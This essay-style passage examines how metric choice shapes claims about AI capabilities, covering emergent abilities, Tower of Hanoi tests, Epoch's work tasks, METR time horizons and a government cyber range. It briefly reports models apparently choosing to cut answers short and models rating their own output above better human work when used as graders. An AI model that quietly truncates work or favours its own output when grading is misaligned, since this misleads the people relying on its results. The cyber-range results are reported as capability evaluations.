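Scientists can also use a measurement and its calibration to correct each other. Perović (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, examined how physicists measure the mass of the top quark, an elementary particle. According to Zuppone, Perović found that physicists use better identification of certain particles to improve the mass measurement, then use the improved measurement to identify the particles better. The calibration depends on the result, but well-tested theories constrain both.

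In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, Boyd uses Chang's idea to answer Collins. She argues that every calibration relies on an earlier procedure, but the series stops where scientists adopt tentative assumptions, which later results can force them to revise.

One of Boyd's examples shows that revision can take centuries. In the 1660s, Christiaan Huygens built an air pump to compete with Robert Boyle's. He removed the dissolved air from a column of water, then pumped out the air around its tube. The water stayed up, though it should have fallen with so little air pressure to support it. Huygens took this as proof that his pump was good, while Boyle suspected that the pump had left air behind. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer regard the dispute as an experimenter's regress.

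In 1663 Huygens came to London, where Robert Hooke produced the same effect with an English pump. Boyle was still not satisfied, and complained that there was no gauge to show how much air remained. He thought there might be enough air to hold up three or four feet of water.

Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump and published the results in 2015. He estimated that the old pumps had left more than 15% of normal air pressure, enough to support about five feet of water. Unlike Huygens, he could measure the pressure in the vessel, so he did not need the water column to check whether the pump was working.

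## Is the dispute over emergent abilities an experimenter's regress?

One can restate Collins's argument about detectors for the metrics that turn a model's answers into scores:

1. A curve is evidence about whether an ability appeared suddenly only if the metric is a competent measure, meaning one that shows whether the ability is present.
2. No rule determines which metric is a competent measure of a given ability.
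3. Researchers judge a metric partly by whether it produces the curve they expect.
4. In this dispute, they expect different curves.
5. Therefore they cannot agree on which metrics are competent, and plotting more curves cannot settle the dispute.

Both sides accept the first premise, since each has dismissed curves because of the metric used. The second premise replaces Collins's point about skill. Building a laser takes know-how that nobody can fully write down, but a metric is a formula. Researchers use judgement to choose the formula, and anyone who then applies it to the same answers gets the same number.

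The claim that researchers judge metrics by the curves they produce has some support. When Wei and colleagues gave partial credit and the jumps remained, a critic could reply that the new metrics were not close enough to linear. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score and the jumps vanished, defenders could reply that this score did not measure the ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats jumps under accuracy and exact match as unsurprising because those metrics are not smooth, though many tasks improve gradually under the same metrics.

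Each side also has reasons for its choice of metric that don't depend on the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how exact match should behave before they rescored any answers, and Wei appealed to what users want. The dispute is a regress only if reasons like these are not enough to choose a metric.

### Improvement that does not count

The clearest example of possible circular reasoning is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Du and colleagues did not count an early improvement in the Brier score as progress because the score was still worse than 0.75, the score for uniform guessing.

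They applied the same rule to LaMDA's smooth curves and so counted them as evidence for emergence, although Schaeffer and colleagues had counted them as evidence against it. They also rejected the smooth curves in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which showed how well models predicted the correct options. In their view, a proper metric for multiple choice must show whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones.

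This reasoning looks circular. If researchers assume that a model lacks the ability while its loss is above a certain threshold, they must attribute any improvement above that threshold to something else. Once they discount that improvement, the ability seems to begin at the threshold. Someone who expects gradual growth could interpret the same improvement as the ability's first stage.

But Du and colleagues also gave an argument that does not depend on when the ability begins. Suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions without using the question. The one that spreads its probability evenly across the options gets a better Brier score than the one that always favors option A, though neither can do the task. This comparison is a kind of calibration, like the artificial pulses that Weber's critics sent into their bars.

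Their own rule also goes wrong when a model is poorly calibrated. An overconfident model that picks the right option 40 percent of the time still scores worse than 0.75, even though it has learned something.

The average probability of the correct option passes both tests. It is 40 percent for the overconfident model and, if each letter is correct equally often, 25 percent for the two models that know nothing. Researchers can therefore prefer this metric without first deciding how abilities grow, and it too supports Du and colleagues' turning point.

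Collins might ask whether real models are enough like these artificial ones. Suppose a model learns that one wrong option is absurd and moves that option's probability to the other wrong options. The average probability of the correct option stays at 25 percent, although the model has learned something. Researchers can test for this too by looking at the probabilities of the wrong options. As with Weber's bars, each objection leads to another claim that someone can check.

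### Why "sharp" needs a scale

Calibration can show that a metric detects an ability, but not how fast the ability grows. To measure that rate, researchers have to compare amounts of ability, which not every score allows.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of the third. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. One can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because multiplying all the numbers by a constant and adding another does not affect which differences are larger.

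Suppose that four models take a test with answers of 20 tokens, and that each model has half the loss of the one before. If the exact-match formula holds, their scores are:

| Model | Loss per token | Times the loss has halved | Tokens right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 90% | 13.5% |

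Every column ranks the models in the same order, and we can calculate any column from any other. But progress is steady if we count halvings of the loss and slows if we count correct tokens, which rise by 22, 15 and 9 percentage points. Under exact match, almost 12 of the 13.5 percentage points gained come in the last step.

A change is sharp if one step is much larger than the others. A ranking cannot show this because it gives only the order of results. Whether researchers claim that an ability grew sharply or smoothly, they need to argue that equal differences in the metric they use represent equal differences in ability. A smooth loss curve alone therefore cannot establish that the ability grew smoothly.

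Exact match is an interval scale for how often a model is right, so a rise from 2 to 14 percent means twelve more correct answers in every hundred. That is enough to show that correct answers became much more frequent, but treating their frequency as the amount of ability requires further argument.

If a score stays exactly the same over a range of model sizes and then rises, it does so under any rescoring that keeps the scores in the same order. This makes Du and colleagues' turning point more robust than claims about steepness. But a curve can look flat because the test is too coarse. Models A and B would probably both score zero on a test with a thousand questions, although B succeeds about 3,000 times as often.

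Two metrics can also rank the same models in different orders. The overconfident model that is right 40 percent of the time beats a uniform guesser on accuracy but loses to it on the Brier score, so choosing between those metrics involves more than choosing a scale.

In image recognition, the ranking of models is more stable than the differences between their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Changing the metric left the ranking largely intact, but when experts allowed several correct labels per photograph, the gains from one model to the next shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that we can't expect scores to stay the same across metrics. At most, the ranking stays the same or we can infer one score from another. A stable ranking can show whether a field is making progress,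 but not whether the progress was sudden.

A numerical definition of sharpness does not avoid the problem. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues classed a set of scores as possibly emergent when the gap between the highest and lowest was more than 100 times the median difference between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues consider this criterion debatable. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, this ratio, called breakthroughness, is 321 across all eight models but 15 across the five largest. The same ability would therefore count as emergent or not depending on whether testers included models with fewer than a billion parameters.

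### What each criterion assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues favour continuous metrics, and so treat an ability as something a model can have in degrees. That makes sense for addition, where a model can get more and more digits right, but less sense for recalling a password, because someone who remembers most of the characters still cannot log in.

Continuity also does not single out one metric, because every score in the table above changes continuously with the loss. Researchers who insist on continuous metrics can still get an abrupt change they did not expect, since even the loss dropped abruptly when small transformers learned to compute parities.

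Wei would judge a metric by how close it is to what users need. Whether a model has an ability then depends on what the model is used for. An accountant needs every digit of a sum to be right, while someone estimating the size of a crowd may need only the first digit. The same model could therefore appear to learn addition suddenly by one person's standard and gradually by the other's.

Exact match can also reflect users' needs less well than it seems to. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) cites a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task after an update because the test did not allow for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. People can recognise this as a fault in the test whatever they think about emergence.

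Both sides accept prediction as a criterion, but a forecaster first has to choose what to predict. If researchers trust the loss because it predicts exact match, they already treat exact match as the final standard. They could instead look for a measure that predicts results on many tests, but such a measure may reflect a model's size more than any particular ability.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found this problem in two methods that estimate a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. One method comes from research on human intelligence and the other from scaling laws. The main capability extracted by each method was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Such a measure would rise smoothly with model size even if some abilities appeared suddenly.

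Kearns proposes a model that separates size from capability, and reports that it predicts held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method. Kearns's model can help researchers find out what a benchmark measures, but it assumes that size affects capabilities in the way scaling laws describe, so it is not an independent test of whether capabilities grow smoothly.

### Evidence from inside the network

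Krakauer and colleagues want to judge emergence by what happens inside a model. They give the example of a fluid, which physicists can describe by its total mass and pressure without tracking each molecule. This simpler description works because of how the molecules behave together, and it does not require an abrupt change. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if the model can perform the task because it has formed new internal representations that, like the description of the fluid, are simpler than the details they replace.

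By this standard, a sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may work only once its last component is in place, and the resulting jump in performance does not make the improvement emergent. They also question the comparison with freezing water, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge and varied body of text, or both.

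Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, as a possible case of emergence. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves. Krakauer and colleagues therefore leave the case open. Another candidate they mention is a model whose test loss fell abruptly as it acquired an internal representation of syntax.

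Internal evidence can show whether similar scores come from different mechanisms, which no metric applied to answers can do. But researchers still need a behavioural measure to find the mechanism responsible for an ability. In the attention-pattern study, for example, they identified the relevant heads by how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. Researchers can then use each kind of evidence to correct the other, much as in Chang's account of thermometers.

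People who study the inside of a model can also disagree about what would count as emergence. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík imagines that developers had only trained large models. Nobody could then define emergence by comparing sizes, but the abilities would still have arisen from something. Havlík concludes that an ability is emergent if it belongs to the whole network and not to its individual neurons, even if it develops gradually, so no performance curve could count against emergence under his definition. Krakauer and colleagues require evidence of a new and simpler internal organisation, and they find that evidence incomplete for every kind of claim they examine.

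### What it means to have a capability

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with traits such as intelligence, which they can measure only through tests. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe several signs of it. The test looks like a good match for the ability, its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities, and its conditions resemble those in which people will use the model.

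Agreement between tests is better evidence of how models rank than of how suddenly an ability appeared. The largest GPT-3 model does best on arithmetic under both exact match and edit distance, but the improvement looks more sudden under exact match. If a critic says that only edit distance measures the underlying ability, and a defender says that only exact match does, they will also disagree about which other tests can be used to check the result.

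By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt to do it. They propose a behavioural test for attempts. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

This test provides a second check on the Brier score. A model fails the test if it gives every option the same probability on every question, because its output does not respond to changes that matter. Researchers can detect this failure without knowing when the ability emerges.

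The definition would also change how we interpret some jumps. When Zhao and colleagues retrained copies of a language model on MMLU questions, the copies that scored near zero mostly failed to give valid answers. Harding and Sharadin would discard outputs that are not attempts before calculating a success rate. The jump from zero to 25 percent would then show that some copies had begun to attempt the questions, but not that they had become better at answering them. If very few outputs remain, though, the success rate is weak evidence about the ability.

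However, this definition applies only after someone has decided what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin say so, and offer no rule for choosing between exact match and edit distance. They also let the required success rate depend on the capability. If the required rate is 5 percent, three-digit addition appears in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. If it is 50 percent, addition appears at 175 billion, and if it is 90 percent, none of the eight models can add.

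Some newer definitions explicitly include a metric or a threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) ties each capability to a metric and counts it as present if the average score stays significantly above a baseline and does not depend on small changes of wording. With a single cutoff, every ability goes from absent to present in one step, however gradually the score rises, so the suddenness comes from the definition and is not evidence about the model.

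*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the probability of solving a task, one below which the task is practically impossible and one above which a model solves it reliably. These make it possible to measure how much larger a model has to be to get from one to the other, but the result depends on where the thresholds are set. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition goes from below 1 percent to above 80 percent over a 26-fold increase in parameters. If the lower threshold is 0.5 percent instead, the increase is 230-fold.

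*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions. One wrong answer does not show that a capability is missing, since the question may be ambiguous or the program that reads the answers may have made a mistake. This definition makes the verdict depend less on one benchmark, but testers still have to score the answers within each group.

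Freiesleben and Zezulka do more to break the circle, because they treat validity as a property of an inference from a score, not of the metric itself. A measurement supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, and researchers should state each assumption and look for evidence for it. They then don't need one metric that suits every purpose. They can use exact match to draw conclusions about how often users get correct sums, and loss to draw conclusions about how well a model predicts text.

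To conclude that an ability itself grew suddenly, researchers must also assume that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Neither Wei's appeal to users nor Schaeffer and colleagues' appeal to continuity justifies that assumption. When the evidence for an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a narrower conclusion, as they do for ImageNet, where they rely on rankings. Here, the narrower conclusion is close to Wei and colleagues' original definition, that larger models have an ability smaller ones lack. It still requires an agreed standard for having the ability, but not an interval scale.

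*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) describes a different circle. Developers select systems that do well on a benchmark, and researchers gradually come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark rewards. Developers can change models to suit a test, whereas physicists cannot change gravitational waves to suit a detector. This circle probably explains little about GPT-3's results on arithmetic problems, very few of which appeared in its training data.

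Kalaitzidis proposes that researchers set out a theory of the capability, work out which mechanisms it requires, and then check whether a system without those mechanisms could still pass the test. People with different theories will arrive at different requirements, so the method clarifies their disagreement but does not always resolve it. Kalaitzidis says that researchers should reject the method if its criteria predict behaviour in new conditions no better than standard benchmarks do, so the choice of theory is also tested by prediction.

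### What the comparison with physics leaves out

The comparison with Weber's dispute is weak in an important respect. Physicists disagreed about what their detectors had registered and whether each group had built and run its apparatus properly. Language model researchers can save a model's answers and probabilities once and score them with every metric. Nobody disputes that GPT-3 got 80.4 percent of three-digit sums right, or that changing the metric can change the shape of a curve. Outsiders cannot always get the outputs of a company's model, but this lack of access does not create a regress.

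The physicists also disagreed about whether waves strong enough to move Weber's bars were arriving several times a day, and the answer did not depend on their definitions. But once researchers have plotted an ability under every metric, there may be no further fact about whether it was truly sudden.

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to describe the facts without that word. Between the two largest GPT-3 models, the share of correct sums rises almost tenfold, while the loss on general text should fall by less than a fifth. Both sides can accept this description, so any remaining argument over whether to call the change "emergent" is only about the word.

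Another part of the dispute comes from different aims. Wei wants to reward correct answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues want to forecast. These aims are compatible, since a developer can use exact match to decide whether a model is good enough to release and a continuous metric to plan the next one.

Several factual questions also remain, but they do not lead to a regress, because researchers can gather evidence on each without first agreeing on how suddenly the ability appeared. They can check whether results from small models predict a larger model's exact-match score, whether a network has reorganised internally, and whether an improving Brier score reflects knowledge of the questions.

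The circle is hardest to avoid when people ask how sharply the ability itself grew, apart from any particular score. Even then, the problem is more like the one Chang found with thermometers than the one Collins found with Weber's bars. Metrics put on a common scale, with guessing at 0 and perfect answers at 100, can agree at both ends and differ in between, as mercury, alcohol and water thermometers do. Physicists eventually had a theory of heat that gave them reasons to prefer one temperature scale. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a theory of capabilities for determining which tasks need only a larger model and which need a new internal organisation. Without one, researchers can measure how sharply a score rises, but they have no comparable basis for choosing a scale of ability.

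## Do current disputes over what models can do turn on the choice of measure?

Current disputes depend partly on the choice of measure. In four recent ones, changing the measure changes the conclusion, but so does changing the task, the set-up or the standard that a model has to meet. Researchers have corrected some mistakes by using better tests, and results from newer models have settled one question. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how good a result has to be before it counts.

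### Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they reported that accuracy fell to zero on puzzles above a certain size, and suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which n discs of different sizes start stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. Each score came from about 25 answers.

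This is exact match applied to very long answers, so even a model that rarely makes a mistake will fail on large puzzles. The table assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of its other moves.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of a perfect answer. Accuracy therefore falls steeply as discs are added, even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

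The scores of one model, DeepSeek-R1, fit this explanation. It solved the 8-disc puzzle 18.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of 99.3 percent per move. At that reliability, it should solve the 9-disc puzzle about 3 percent of the time and would have a more than 40 percent chance of failing all 25 attempts. The collapse in its accuracy at 9 discs is therefore not enough alone to show that the model reasoned differently on larger puzzles.

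Constant reliability per move does not explain where the first mistakes occurred, because it would typically put them at about the same move in any puzzle that is long enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 40 to 50 with 8 discs and around move 100 with 10 discs, but sometimes before move 50 with 12. A typical first mistake at move 45 implies a reliability of about 98.5 percent per move. At that rate the model would solve only 62 percent of 5-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. The model therefore became less reliable on some larger puzzles, and whole-solution scoring does not explain why.

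Critics proposed that the models were reaching their output limits. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, while most of the models could write at most 64,000. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 discs, and therefore suggests that they chose to stop early. The comment cites a replication in which one model wrote that it would leave out the rest to keep the answer short.

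Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models typically failed by making a wrong move 10 to 20 percent of the way through the solution, far from any limit. Both sides could be partly right. A model that predicts a puzzle will be too long to work through may list moves without working each one out. That would explain why some first mistakes came earlier with 12 discs than with 10, and why the models wrote shorter chains of thought on the largest puzzles. To find out, researchers would have to read the answers as well as score them.

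The Apple team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, so that it always chose the most probable token. It still failed the Tower of Hanoi with 8 or more discs, and the team concluded that random slips in long answers were not the main cause. But there is only one puzzle of each size, and without randomness a model gives the same answer every time. The test therefore amounts to one attempt per size, which is weak evidence about reliability.

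Another objection concerned a clear mistake in the test that used the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that models had received zeros for not solving the puzzle with six or more pairs, which is impossible with the three-person boat that Apple used. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from their revised paper. Their main finding on this puzzle still held, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

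The remaining disagreement is about what to give credit for. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The full list has 32,767 moves, far more than the models could write out. They wrote correct programs with "very high accuracy", but Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using one to letting software do the integrals in a maths exam. In their own experiment, giving models the algorithm did not help them list the moves correctly.

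So these models could write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs but could not reliably work through the steps by hand for 9. Someone who needs the puzzle solved would accept the program, while someone studying whether a model can follow a long procedure would not. More data will not settle which of the two abilities should be called "reasoning". The broader claim about fundamental barriers has held up less well, since later models complete long chains of dependent steps in the cyber tests below, though they can use software tools there.

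### Epoch AI's work tests

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), so all six score zero by that measure.

Epoch's staff also graded by hand how much of the standard each piece of work met. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points and OpenAI's did not improve, a difference that does not appear in the pass-or-fail results.

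However, an average of 82 percent doesn't show how close a model is to passing. Suppose each task has ten requirements, and a model has an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten on 14 percent of tasks, compared with about 1 percent if the chance were 65 percent. But if the model fails the same two requirements on every task, it passes none until it learns to meet both, and may then pass nearly all of them.

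The kind of requirement a model misses also matters. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An analysis that misses the key finding may be worth little even if the rest is correct, so partial credit can overstate its usefulness.

An employer could also choose a different pass mark from Epoch's. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. An organisation that would have hired a contractor for the task could reasonably say that these models can do it. Epoch wanted to know how close AI is to doing its employees' jobs, so the employee standard suited its question.

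The choice of tasks changes the result in a way that rescoring can't. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's capability index but are 17 points apart on its work tasks. Their predecessors were also close on the index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Yet GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

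A rival test reverses the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. The research firm SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable. More testing can show which kinds of work each model does well, but an overall ranking also depends on how much weight each kind gets.

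People who agree about a model's output can still describe the model very differently if they use different standards. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Epoch instead asked whether the models' work was good enough for its own purposes.

Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an organisation that used them as graders to save money might have concluded that they had passed. The test would be faulty whatever standard the organisation had chosen.

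### METR's time horizons

METR turns pass-or-fail results into a continuous measure. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes people, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much faster.

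In November 2026, METR reported new figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because the tasks had changed, the one-hour and 27-hour figures can't be used to calculate an exact growth rate.

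A success rate of 50 percent is too low for many uses, and METR also reports horizons for 80 percent. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. As long as b stays the same from model to model, requiring a higher success rate divides every horizon by the same number. The doubling time doesn't change, so people can agree on how fast horizons are growing without agreeing on which success rate matters.

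The exact-match formula shows why a horizon can grow so fast. The table applies the formula to tasks with many steps as reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent.

| Measure | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-step task | 37% | 90% |
| Success on a 1,000-step task | 0.004% | 37% |
| Horizon at 50% success | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Horizon at 80% success | 22 steps | 223 steps |

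Reliability per step rises by less than one percentage point, while both horizons grow tenfold. If measured only on the 1,000-step task, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. A time horizon avoids this kind of jump because it combines tasks of many lengths.

But it does not show whether individual abilities improve smoothly. The fitted curve is smooth whatever the data look like, and a model that suddenly learned one skill would succeed on only some of the tasks it had failed before. A steady doubling also proves that ability grows steadily only if going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from 16 hours to 32.

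Another problem was that the tasks were too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 77 percent of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 36 hours succeeds on 82 percent, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate by many hours. This is the reverse of the resolution problem with the small GPT-3 models, because the tests now contain too few failures. Longer tasks reduce the problem but cost more, since timing two people on each of 40 tasks that take 40 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

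Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people generalise too far from these results, and its first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A horizon measured on software tasks with checkable answers doesn't establish that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, though the graph circulates widely as a sign of this. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, while none of the models in Epoch's test met the employee standard. These findings are compatible because Epoch's tasks include work such as graphic design and research planning, which can't be checked automatically.

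METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. So better tests have partly made up for the shortage of long tasks, and could cover a wider range of work. The choice between a 50, 80 or 99 percent success rate depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out an attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes results from the hardest range the institute has built. The range imitates the network of a company with strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

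GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds the institute's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

These counts are too lopsided to be due to chance. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the models differ in more than scale, so the change from Sol to Astra is not emergence in the 2022 sense.

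Success on the whole range is an all-or-nothing score for a long task, and a finer measure might show that Sol gets partway through. The AI Security Institute has published such a measure for an earlier, weakly defended range with 32 planned steps, which it expected to take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the total. Partial credit is harder to define on the new range because it has no planted route, and so no planned sequence of steps to count. Barak described the same difficulty for tasks nobody has solved yet.

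The contrast is less extreme on a test made of many separate problems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Sol clearly had some of the skills involved. The challenges are different from the range, so they don't show how far Sol got there, but they show that "never" and "always" exaggerate the general difference between the two models.

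Pass-or-fail scores also miss differences between models that always pass. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, with median costs of $429 and $168. The newer model was almost three times as fast, though both have perfect scores. The five hours in the title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run.

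*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the institute that built the test had expected the range to last much longer, and that a British minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until the following year. As with the Word in Context results, informed people guessed wrong, but this does not show that a forecast from finer measures would have failed.

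The main fault in the test was a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold. The runs therefore do not show how often the models could have broken in from outside. No metric can fix this, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

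The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not what a member of the public could do with them or whether they would escape detection. Under these conditions, two newer models can compromise a well-secured simulated network without a planted route, and this finding doesn't depend on how partial credit is awarded.

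People still have to choose how often a model must succeed before they should worry. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the earlier range, has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The same model may be useless to an employer who has to check and redo the other seven pieces of work. A low threshold therefore makes sense when testing for dangerous abilities, and a high one when testing whether a model can replace an employee.
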